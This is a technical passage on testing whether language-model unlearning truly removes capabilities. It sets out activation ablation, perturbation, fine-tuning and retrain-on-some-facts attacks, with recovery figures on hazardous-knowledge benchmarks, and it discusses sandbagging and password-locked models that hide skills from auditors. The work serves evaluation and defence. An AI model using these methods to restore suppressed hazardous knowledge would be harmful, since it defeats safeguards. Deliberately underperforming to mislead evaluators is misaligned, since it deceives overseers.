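*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on the same forbidden text, and took the average difference at each layer as the direction in which unlearning had pushed them. While the unlearned model answered questions, the researchers removed whatever part of its activations lay along that direction. With $\hat{r}$ for the direction, scaled to length one, the new activations are

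$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r} .$$

The RMU model's accuracy rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model, and its general ability hardly changed. The NPO model's accuracy recovered only to 45.1%. The paper interprets this as a sign of deeper unlearning, though NPO had also damaged general ability more than RMU had.

This attack is unlikely to have injected the answers, because it only removes one component per layer, and each direction is an average over many prompts rather than specific to one question. The original model helped find the directions, so the team also tried finding them without it, by comparing the unlearned model's activations on forbidden and harmless text. That still raised RMU's score to between 52.5% and 54.6%, with some loss of general ability. Good guessing could produce these lower scores, but 64.7% is well above what it could achieve.

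An evaluator can also add something to the activations. The attack searches for a perturbation $\delta$ at one layer that makes the wanted answer more likely:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \log \Pr(\text{answer} \mid h_\ell + \delta) .$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the perturbation small. Developers use the same technique defensively in latent adversarial training, where they train a model to keep behaving well while an optimiser disturbs its activations. O'Brien and colleagues combined this training with circuit breakers at six layers.

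Perturbation has the same weakness as soft tokens as a test of knowledge, because a large enough $\delta$ aimed at one answer can probably make any model give that answer. The evaluator should therefore look for a single perturbation that works across many questions, test it on other questions, and attack the never-taught model with the same $\epsilon$.

### Why a failed probe doesn't show removal

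Probes and the logit lens found almost no trace of the knowledge in the RMU model, but removing the added directions restored its full score. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, and its activations show only what it has retrieved for the current prompt. RMU scrambles the activations, so later layers never retrieve the fact and probes on those layers can't detect it.

With ELM, probes did poorly on plain questions but had high accuracy when Hindi filler preceded the same questions, even though the weights were identical. A probe result therefore applies only to the prompts that produced the activations. A linear probe can also miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

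How a model fails doesn't reliably show whether it has lost the capability, either. A model trained with RMU usually produces gibberish, which at least suggests interference. But in *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with a direction associated with truthfulness. Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, while its accuracy on one test of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. With other directions, they controlled sentiment, refusals and the language of the output. A developer could use the same kind of training to make a model refuse politely instead of producing gibberish, without removing any more of the knowledge.

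### Patching in the original model's activations

Patching can help locate what a scoping method changed. The evaluator runs the original and scoped models on the same question, copies selected activations from the original into the scoped model, and checks whether the scoped model then gives the original's answer.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used it on Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, after two unlearning methods based on fine-tuning, DPO and gradient difference. They chose 10 well-known concepts per model and 10 questions on each. Their analysis treats part of each layer, the MLP, as a memory:

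$$\mathbf{M} = \mathbf{m}\,W_V .$$

The rows of $W_V$, called value vectors, are weights that store facts. The coefficients $\mathbf{m}$ are activations that determine how strongly the model uses each row. Attention, another part of the layer, moves information between positions in the text. Unlearning could have changed any of the three, so Hong and colleagues restored each one separately, across five neighbouring layers at a time.

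They measured success by comparing the scores that each model gave to possible next tokens, over 30 tokens of output. If $E_u$ is the average squared difference between the unlearned and original models, and $E_r$ is the difference after restoration, then

$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{E_r}{E_u} .$$

A value of 0 means that restoring the part made no difference, and 1 means that the output matched the original model's.

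| What they restored | Knowledge recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 |
| Attention, in middle or late layers | Above 0.3 to 0.4 |
| MLP coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention and coefficients together | Above 0.9 at best |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the stored facts alone and changed how the model retrieves them.

The value-vector result can't establish this alone. If unlearning had erased the facts and also reduced the coefficients, restoring the old value vectors would still have had little effect, because the model wouldn't have used them. The last row of the table is more informative. It combines the original model's coefficients and attention with the unlearned model's value vectors, and the output was nearly right. That would be unlikely if training had erased those vectors.

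However, the restored activations came from the original model, which could answer the questions. By the last layers, that model has mostly computed the answer, so its coefficients may carry much of it. The score also measures how close the output is to the original model's, not whether the facts are correct. Patching is therefore much better for locating a change than for proving that the scoped model could have answered unaided. A useful control is to patch in activations that the original model produced for a different question. If the score rises nearly as much, the patch has mostly restored the original model's general style of output, not the fact.

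## Fine-tuning attacks: how to run them and how strong they must be

In a fine-tuning attack, the evaluator trains the scoped model a little further and then repeats the test. In 2024, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* showed that five examples of permitted material can be enough to restore most of the lost accuracy. After fine-tuning on them, an RMU version of Zephyr-7B went from 29.9% to 62.4% on the WMDP biology questions, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five permitted examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights already.

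A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the capability may be gone or the evaluator may have chosen settings that would not have recovered it from any model. A fine-tuning attack has many settings, and one poor choice can make a fragile scoping method look robust.

### Choosing the training data

The evaluator can fine-tune the model on the forgotten material, on related material that the model is allowed to keep, or on unrelated text. For a model that should have lost cooking, these might be recipes, food chemistry and film reviews.

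| Training data | What a recovery suggests | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten material | Someone who has the material can restore the capability | Whether more training or better settings would have worked |
| Related permitted material | The capability was probably hidden, provided the data doesn't overlap with it | Whether the forgotten material would have worked |
| Unrelated text | Even ordinary customisation may undo the restriction | Almost everything about a determined attacker |

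Training on forgotten material is usually the strongest attack, but it may re-teach the answers as well as uncover them. Permitted material is less ambiguous, but it may not reach the relevant weights. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, give a simple reason. Where a layer computes $y = Wx$, the gradient for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\, x_j .$$

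If a weight's input $x_j$ is active when the model reads recipes but close to zero when it reads food chemistry, training on food chemistry will hardly change that weight. Damage that a scoping method has done to the weight will survive the attack, and the evaluator won't learn whether training on a few recipes would have repaired it.

Their experiments show how much the data can matter. They took a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model that knew TOFU's invented authors, unlearned a tenth of the authors, and then attacked the result. They measured recovery by extraction strength. For an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, let $k$ be the smallest number of opening tokens the evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest correctly. Then

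$$ES = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|} .$$

A value near 1 means the model needs almost no help. A model retrained without the authors scored 0.060, and an RMU model scored 0.035. Fine-tuning the RMU model for one pass on the permitted authors raised its score to 0.039, and one pass on the forgotten authors raised it to 0.038. Fine-tuning on both sets together raised it to 0.461.

An evaluator who ran either of the first two attacks would have found no sign of recovery. The combined set is ten times as large as the forgotten set, so one pass involves about ten times as many training steps, and the kind of data doesn't entirely account for the difference in results. A different RMU model in the same paper recovered to 0.291 with permitted data alone and 0.420 with forgotten data alone. The evaluator can't know in advance which source will work, so it makes sense to try each separately and then a mixture.

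### Examples, steps and weights

With $n$ examples, batches of $b$ examples and $e$ passes through the data, training takes about

$$s = \frac{n\,e}{b}$$

steps. Sixty-four examples can therefore mean one step or several hundred. A report that gives only the number of examples doesn't tell the reader how much training took place. Few examples with many passes suit a question about an attacker with little data. Many examples with one pass suit an attacker who has a library but little computing power.

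The evaluator next has to decide whether to train every weight or only a LoRA add-on. LoRA takes less compute, but it restricts the changes the attack can make, so full fine-tuning might still work where a LoRA attack fails. Full fine-tuning isn't always stronger in practice, partly because it needs different settings. Che and colleagues found that the two methods performed differently from model to model, and they took the better result for each model. An evaluator with enough compute should also run both and take the better result.

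If the developer applied the restriction with LoRA, the evaluator also has to decide whether to train the developer's adapter further or to merge it into the weights and train a new one. The second attack is more relevant when the developer will release only merged weights. The two attacks can give very different results after the same number of training steps.

### The optimiser and the learning rate

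An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient $g$ by the learning rate $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g .$$

AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, show that without its running averages and weight decay it reduces to

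$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g) .$$

If a gradient is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.0001, SGD moves the weight by 0.0000001 and this simplified AdamW moves it by 0.0001, a thousand times as far. A learning rate that works for AdamW can therefore be far too small for SGD.

Chen and colleagues varied these two settings across attacks on one RMU model, each using one pass over the same data. Utility here is a score for how well the model retains the abilities it was supposed to keep.

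| Optimiser | Learning rate | Extraction strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.035 | 0.581 |
| AdamW | 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.584 |
| AdamW | 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.587 |
| AdamW | 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.592 |
| AdamW | 0.00005 | 0.358 | 0.550 |
| AdamW | 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.445 |
| SGD | 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.581 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.574 |
| Adafactor | 0.0001 | 0.088 | 0.274 |
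| Adagrad | 0.0001 | 0.597 | 0.590 |

SGD recovered essentially nothing from any of the attacked models. Adafactor ruined them all, including the retrained reference, whose utility fell from 0.593 to 0.297. Neither result is evidence of robustness, because the SGD runs barely trained the models and the Adafactor runs damaged them too much to measure what capability remained. The experiment also doesn't show that SGD is a bad optimiser for attackers, since both optimisers ran at only one learning rate and SGD might work well at a much higher one.

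The best learning rate also depends on the scoping method. It was 0.00002 for an RMU model, but 0.00005 for an NPO model and for a model scoped with Chen and colleagues' own pruning method, which sets selected weights to zero. At 0.0001, the three models had nearly identical extraction strengths (0.134, 0.134 and 0.129), but at 0.00002, the RMU model's was 0.611 and the pruned model's was 0.178. Testing every method at a single rate can therefore hide a large difference between methods or exaggerate one.

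A sensible search covers learning rates spaced a factor of two or three apart, with a separate search for each model, optimiser and choice of LoRA or full fine-tuning. The best result should lie inside the range, not at either end. If recovery is still rising at the highest rate, the search needs to include higher rates.

### When to stop

More training doesn't always produce more recovery. In one experiment in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026), an unwanted behaviour returned on 82.5% of test questions after 10 training examples but on only 56.3% after 25. An evaluator who tested only the final model would have missed the peak.

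It is better to fix the maximum length of the run in advance, save the model at several points during training, and test every saved version. The evaluator can stop early if recovery has levelled off over several versions, or if general ability has collapsed. A lack of early recovery isn't a good reason to stop, because some models show little or no recovery at first and then regain the capability suddenly.

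As with prompts, the evaluator should choose the best run on half of the questions and report its score on the other half.

Very long attacks can also teach the model new material. When Chen and colleagues trained for ten passes instead of one, the RMU model's extraction strength rose from 0.461 to 0.999. But the retrained reference, which had never been trained on the authors, rose from 0.068 to 0.365, so the attack was teaching a good deal by then. Running the same attack on the reference shows roughly when this teaching begins.

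### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of attacks. For each of their eight unlearning methods, they saved eight versions of the Llama model as training progressed. They also included one TAR model that its developers had published, for a total of 65 models.

Five of their attacks changed only the prompt. Two searched for token strings with the help of gradients (GCG and a similar method called AutoPrompt), one searched for strings that the model finds probable, one had another language model propose and improve a suffix, and one was a prefix written by hand. The other six changed the model itself:

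- A perturbation of the numbers that represent the input tokens.
- A perturbation of the activations at a later layer.
- Pruning, which here set the 15% of weights that seemed least important to zero.
- LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text.
- LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers.
- Full fine-tuning on biology papers.

The biology papers came from either the forget set or the retain set. Each attack had to work on any question. The prompt attacks, for example, used one string for all questions rather than a new one for each answer. This makes it less likely that an attack simply forced the right letter.

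For each method, they reported the version with the best unlearning score. These are the accuracies on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 0.25:

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
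| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

RepNoise pushes the model's activations on forbidden text towards random noise, and PB&J removes directions in the activations that matter more for forbidden text than for other text.

Prompt attacks raised the scores of five of the eight methods by only one or two points. Changes to activations or weights raised four of those five scores to between 0.64 and 0.67. The exception was TAR, whose model could barely write fluent text. An evaluator who used only prompts would have found almost nothing wrong with representation rerouting.

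The first row is a useful control. A prompt attack raised even the original model's score by five points, so a gain of that size doesn't require hidden knowledge. RMU's rise from 0.26 to 0.34 is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge, but its rise to 0.57 is stronger evidence.

### How fast the unlearning came undone

Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reliably undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. They write that every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes one attack of 25 steps and three of 50, each with 400 examples. Some of the best results may therefore have taken more than 16 steps.

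The general finding doesn't depend on those longer runs. The shortest attack took a single step on 64 passages of permitted biology, with all the weights free to change, and raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning also took much less compute than searching for prompts. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes to develop its strings, whereas even a 50-step fine-tuning attack processes only a few hundred passages.

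A single small update on 64 passages of permitted biology probably did not teach the model the answers to so many questions about hazardous biology. More likely, the unlearning had changed something the model needed to answer many of those questions, and the update changed it back.

### What three components can explain

Running eleven attacks takes a lot of work, so it would help to know whether they measure different things. Che and colleagues built a table $A$ with a row for each model and a column for each attack, where $A_{ij}$ is the rise in accuracy of model $i$ under attack $j$. They subtracted each column's average and multiplied each row by the square root of that model's unlearning score, so that broken models had little influence. They then used principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that reproduce as much of the table's variation as possible.

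Three scores accounted for 89% of the variation in the table. If the attacks exploited unrelated weaknesses, close to eleven would be needed. The first score mainly separated LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology from all the other attacks. The success rates of the prompt attacks were correlated at 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that resisted one usually resisted the others.

An evaluator with limited time should therefore run attacks of different kinds, such as one prompt search, one change to the activations and one fine-tuning attack. Together these test more ways of recovering the capability than three prompt searches, which are likely to give similar results.

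The 89% figure needs some care because all 65 models come from the same original model, and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. The analysis also used the raw size of the gains, so attacks with large and varied effects dominated it. An attack that failed on nearly every model would contribute little variation, even if it worked on a few models for some unusual reason. The result doesn't show that a twelfth attack would follow the same pattern.

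### Using fine-tuning to anticipate unseen prompts

The developer of a chat service may care mainly about prompts that nobody has discovered yet. Che and colleagues used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for these, and tested whether fine-tuning results could have predicted how well the attacks would work. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. They therefore call fine-tuning a conservative estimate. If it recovers 10 points, a new prompt will probably recover no more than that.

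They tried a harder test with a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the rest of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. This one new attack did better on the other five, so fine-tuning tends to give a conservative estimate but doesn't guarantee one.

Fine-tuning also gives a cautious estimate of the size of the risk, but it isn't necessarily good at ranking models. The success of pruning, fine-tuning on unrelated text and perturbing the activations all tracked the success of prompt attacks quite closely. Adding attacks on the model itself to prompt attacks improved predictions of the worst prompt result, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 when four attacks were used as predictors.

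The estimate doesn't carry over well to other tests. Attack success on WMDP was mostly a weak predictor of results on the institute's own biology evaluation after the team controlled for each model's ordinary WMDP score. An evaluator interested in laboratory planning, for example, should repeat the fine-tuning attack with questions on that topic.

Some methods make a model hard to fine-tune. Fine-tuning such a model may recover less of the capability than a good prompt could, so the evaluator should still run the prompt attacks.

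### Newer methods, and why they are harder to test

Two lines of work from 2026 show how researchers have responded. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, mainly wanted to reduce side effects. Their method, K-FADE, estimates how strongly each possible change to the weights would alter the model's output on the retain set. It then pushes the forget-set text away, mostly through changes that would alter the other output very little. One step is

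$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}_F(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_F$ rises as the forget-set text becomes less likely, and $G$ measures the sensitivity of the retain-set output. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ shrinks the step in sensitive directions.

K-FADE suppressed the forget set and disturbed the rest of the model less than earlier methods did, but fine-tuning on various datasets still weakened the suppression. McKinney and colleagues propose saving the unlearning update and applying it again after fine-tuning. This often worked, and worked better than re-applying the updates of other methods.

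Repairing a model after fine-tuning could be a practical defence for a company with a fine-tuning service, because the customer only gets the repaired model. A test of such a service should attack the repaired model and check that the repair hasn't undone the customer's legitimate training. With open weights, the repair gives no protection because an attacker would skip it, so the evaluator should skip it too.

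*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* instead tries to make the original change last. Its analysis divides the model's activations on the forget set into directions and orders them by variance, meaning how much the activations differ along each one. Relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change along the few high-variance directions where ordinary unlearning mostly acts. In a simplified model of training, the share that an attack of $T$ steps recovers along direction $k$ is about

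$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance and $c$ is a constant.

Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By this formula, an attack long enough to undo 99% of the change along the first will undo only about 4.5% along the second. The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the high-variance directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that the training acts on the remaining directions.

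The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The attacker trained the model with the capability removed on most of the removed facts, and the test used the rest.

| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
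| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the layers' MLPs, their memory-like parts, away from their original values. CIR, an earlier technique, removes the dominant directions from each gradient update. The best combination's score rose by fewer than 6 points under attack, and its MMLU score was 64.7, compared with 65.1 for the original model. This is a large improvement, but MCU hardly helped when added to RMU alone, and CIR accounts for most of the gain with MLP Breaking.

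The formula also suggests caution about such results, because if the low-variance directions recover slowly, a short attack will make the method look better than it would against an attacker who trains for longer. The paper argues that even unlimited training couldn't reliably restore these directions, because the gradients from different examples tend to cancel out. A much longer attack would test this claim. It would also test the result from Choi and colleagues, who report less recovery when unlearning updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of treating its entries separately.

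### A restriction that held for ten examples

Tang and Khanna's experiments show what can happen just after a short test ends. They targeted a behaviour rather than knowledge. When a system prompt tells certain models to please the user, they agree with false statements even though they know the right answer. Tang and Khanna trained two models with 32 billion weights, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1, to give the same answer under this pressure as without it. They wanted the models to lose this habit but still know the truth.

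They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on examples of the old behaviour, one per training step, and measured the share of questions on which the model agreed with the user's false claim at least once in three attempts. Before any unlearning, this share was 71.1% for QwQ and 63.1% for R1.

| Model | Before the attack | 10 examples | 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, attack on the existing add-on | 1.1% | 65.2% | 85.7% |
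| QwQ, merged weights with a new add-on | – | 2.2% and 3.3% | 88.3% |
| QwQ, hardened | 3.3% | 4.0% | 85.7% |
| R1, attack on the existing add-on | 4.9% | 82.5% | 56.3% |
| R1, hardened | 7.8% | 10.7% | 24.3% |

The merged QwQ model kept its restriction in both runs with 10 fine-tuning examples but lost it completely by 25, so it would have passed a 10-example test. An evaluator could easily have chosen that test, since most open models are released as merged weights.

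Even the number 10 is misleading, because only three of the first 10 examples for QwQ showed the model agreeing with a mistaken user, which is what the test measured. The other seven came from a different set of situations. When Tang and Khanna used 10 examples of the tested behaviour against the existing add-on, the rate rose to 79.5% instead of 65.2%. In another QwQ model, unlearned on a different selection of data, the original 10 examples raised the rate to only 2.6% in one run and 18.3% in another, while 10 relevant ones raised it to 79.9%. Evaluators should therefore check both how many attack examples there are and whether they are the same kind as the test questions.

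The type of data mattered too. Training QwQ for a hundred steps on its own honest answers to related questions did not restore dishonesty, leaving it at 2.2%. In Che and colleagues' models, by contrast, training on permitted biology papers had quickly restored ability in biology. It seems that to restore a behaviour, the attacker may need examples of that behaviour.

The "hardened" models in the table were also trained to resist this kind of attack. During unlearning, the developer repeatedly simulated 16 steps of an attacker's training and adjusted the weights so that the model would stay honest afterwards. This protected both models against 10 examples, but the protection failed by 25 examples for QwQ and by 50 for R1, when R1's rate reached 67.0%. Simulating 32 steps didn't prevent the failure at 25 examples.

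The protection was also quite specific to the attack the developer had simulated. With 10 examples and three times the learning rate, the rate rose to 72.9% for QwQ and 49.5% for R1. Evaluators should therefore keep some attack settings secret from the scoping team, just as they keep topics out of the scoping data. A developer who knows that the test uses 10 examples at a particular learning rate can, even without meaning to, produce a model that resists only that test.

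Tang and Khanna also attacked the hardened models with SGD and found that the models resisted it. But their comparison of attack settings covers only hardened models. Given how SGD performed in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the result would be much more informative if the same setting had broken an unhardened model.

### Checking that an attack was strong enough

No test can show that an attack was as strong as possible, but an evaluator can rule out the most common ways for it to be weak. A failed attack deserves some weight if it passes these checks:

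1. The same attack restores the capability in a model that is known to hide it. This is a positive control, and ideally that model comes from the same original and hides the same capability.
2. The loss on the training data fell. If it didn't, the model learned nothing from the attack.
3. General ability is about where it was before. Otherwise the attack may have destroyed the capability that it was meant to reveal.
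4. The original model keeps its score on the forbidden questions after the same training.
5. The best learning rate lies inside the range tried, and doubling the number of steps adds little.

Chen and colleagues applied a simple version of the first check to their own experiments. They excluded settings in which no model gained at least 0.10 in extraction strength, because they considered those settings too weak to show anything about robustness. In all eight remaining settings, the models pruned with their method recovered less than the RMU and NPO models.

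This is a good way to discard useless settings, but it can't show that the remaining ones were strong enough for every model. If the positive control is too easy to break, a weak attack can look adequate. For example, a learning rate of 0.00001 easily broke RMU, while the pruned model reached only 0.120. The pruned model reached 0.207 at a rate of 0.00005, and after ten passes at 0.00001 it reached 0.752, about twice the reference's 0.365.

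The size of the gain can mislead as well. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 58.3% to 56.2%, and fine-tuning on permitted data then lowered it to 53.5%. Judged only by the change under attack, noise did better than their pruning method, which went from 42.9% to 41.7%, but the noise had removed almost none of the capability in the first place. Reports should always include the original model's score and the scores before and after the attack.

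All this takes time. A short attack took Chen and colleagues about half an hour on a 1-billion-weight model and over an hour on the 14-billion-weight one, and a proper search needs many such runs. They therefore propose a score that needs no attack. It compares the squared weight changes $D$ with two estimates of importance, $F$ for weights that matter mostly for the forget set and $R$ for weights that matter mostly for the retain set:

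$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D) .$$

A high score means that scoping changed mainly the weights that matter for the forgotten material. Across 30 models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of recovery, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. According to the paper, the score is much better at separating selective methods from conventional ones than at ranking the conventional ones. An evaluator could use it to decide which models to attack first, but would still need to attack them.

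### Models that hide a skill on purpose

For a positive control, the evaluator needs a model that certainly has the capability but doesn't show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models for their 2024 paper *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to perform normally when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The model's performance with the password proves that the skill is in the weights and shows how high a full recovery should score.

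That makes it possible to express the strength of an attack as a fraction:

$$r = \frac{a_{attack} - a_{locked}}{a_{password} - a_{locked}},$$

where each $a$ is an accuracy. With invented numbers, suppose the locked model scores 27% on cookery questions, the password raises this to 64%, and an attack without the password raises it to 60%. The attack has recovered $33/37$, or about 89%, of the hidden skill.

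Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the skill completely. Training on one task could also unlock others, even those with a different password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, still often worked when they had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's attempts. They regard fine-tuning as less reliable without good demonstrations, which testers might lack if the model's hidden skill exceeded their own.

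A password lock may be easier to undo than a serious attempt at scoping. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues in 2025, therefore added a harder model that hides its skill through a form of circuit breaking. On multiple-choice questions, prompts could still recover the skill from both the password-locked and circuit-broken models, while steering the activations failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. An evaluator testing a circuit-breaker method should use a circuit-broken control, because an attack that undoes a password lock may still fail against circuit breaking.

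Later work made the evaluators' position more realistic by not telling them which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed (sandbagged). A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models but couldn't do so reliably. Prompting was unreliable, and the first team's models could defeat tests based on ordinary answers by convincingly imitating a weaker model. However, training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought the sandbagging models up to full performance.

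The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who treated every improvement as proof of hiding would have misclassified some of them.

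## Retraining on some removed facts and testing on others

When a fine-tuned model starts to answer correctly, it may have recalled facts that its weights still held, or it may have just learned them from the training data. Very brief fine-tuning can teach the model little, but it may also fail to uncover facts that the weights still hold. Deeb and Roger avoid this trade-off by training the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others.

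Suppose a developer claims to have removed a model's knowledge of when any cookbook was first published. The evaluator trains the model on the publication years of 800 cookbooks, then tests it on 200 others. The answers for those 200 can't be worked out from the training data, so if the model gets most of them right, the years were probably still in its weights before the retraining.

### The procedure

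1. Choose independent facts that the original model knows. Someone who had all but one of them, plus the rest of the training data, should have no realistic way to guess the last one.
2. Apply the scoping method to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V.
4. Fine-tune the scoped model on T.
5. Ask it about V, and repeat the process with a different split.

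Deeb and Roger call this retraining on T. V differs from the held-out topics used to test how far a restriction generalises, because the scoping method used the facts in V and only the retraining leaves them out.

The test assumes that the scoping method suppressed all the facts in much the same way. Training on T then pushes the model to undo the suppression, which should let it recall the facts in V too. The facts therefore need to be similar in kind but unrelated in content, as publication years are.

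Deeb and Roger express the developer's goal as finding the unlearning method $U^*$ that holds up best against the strongest attack:

$$U^* = \arg\min_{U}\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(\mathrm{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

$U$ first removes both T and V from the original weights $\theta$. An attacker who has only T then attacks the resulting model, and the evaluator measures its accuracy on V, averaged over random splits. Retraining is only one possible attack, so the accuracy it reaches may be lower than the maximum over all attacks.

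Other researchers have used similar designs. A few months earlier, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) retrained models on parts of the forget set that didn't contain certain keywords, and the models produced those keywords again. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) gave the attacker only 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested on the rest.

### Four sets of facts

| Dataset | Contents | How the facts are kept independent |
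|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | The dates of different events reveal little about each other |
| MMLU | Academic exam questions | Related subjects stay together, in 10 categories with little in common |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | A filter removes near-duplicates and questions that test a skill |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random years of birth | Nothing connects one person's birth year with another's |

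The model had learned the material in the first three during its original training. It couldn't have known the invented birthdays, so Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on them before trying to remove them.

They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, using four parts as T (628 questions) and one as V. To make the WMDP questions independent, they used a filter that kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Most of the questions it discarded weren't really duplicates.

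The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and the unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. For the main results, Deeb and Roger considered only versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on permitted material. They applied the unlearning methods to facts written as plain sentences but retrained and tested the models with multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't pass by suppressing a single format.

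They tried six learning rates, doubling from 0.0000001 to 0.0000032. At each rate, they trained the model for six passes through T and tested it after every pass. They used the best rate and pass, and averaged the results over two choices of V. With 314 test questions in total, the margin of error is at most about 5.5 points. Choosing the best of 36 results on the test questions themselves adds a small upward bias.

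### How much came back

Retraining restored every unlearned model to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on each of the three datasets from the original training.

Retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years facts so forcefully that accuracy on permitted material dropped to 25%. They also tested a model whose developers had used RepNoise to protect it against fine-tuning. Finding good settings took a longer search, but retraining then worked as well as it did on the original model.

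### Reading the recovery rate

The 88% figure is a recovery rate, which Deeb and Roger define as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}} .$$

They retrain the original model too, so any general improvement at answering the questions raises both figures.

As an illustration, suppose the unlearned model scores 0.62 after retraining and the original scores 0.68. The recovery rate is $0.62/0.68$, or 91%. But the questions have four options, so guessing gives 0.25. Subtracting this from both scores gives

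$$\frac{0.62 - 0.25}{0.68 - 0.25} = \frac{0.37}{0.43} \approx 86\% .$$

The correction makes little difference here, but it matters a lot when recovery is low. Without it, a model that guessed every answer would have a recovery rate of $0.25/0.68$, or 37%.

For Random Birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on incorrect answers. The share of lost knowledge that returned was probably much smaller. In a related experiment, Deeb and Roger trained a model on the birthdays until it got 98% right. If the original model here did equally well, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of about 34%, which is only 13% of the lost knowledge after subtracting chance.

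Chance accuracy, 25%, may still be slightly too low a floor. Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best accuracy was 31.2%. Most of the excess could come from picking the best of 36 results. If the results varied independently, the best would average about 30% for a model that only guessed. With 31.2% as the floor, the recovered share in this example falls to about 5%.

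### Knowledge that the model learned by fine-tuning

In the same test on the birthdays, RMU did worse than the other two methods, since its recovery rate remained high.

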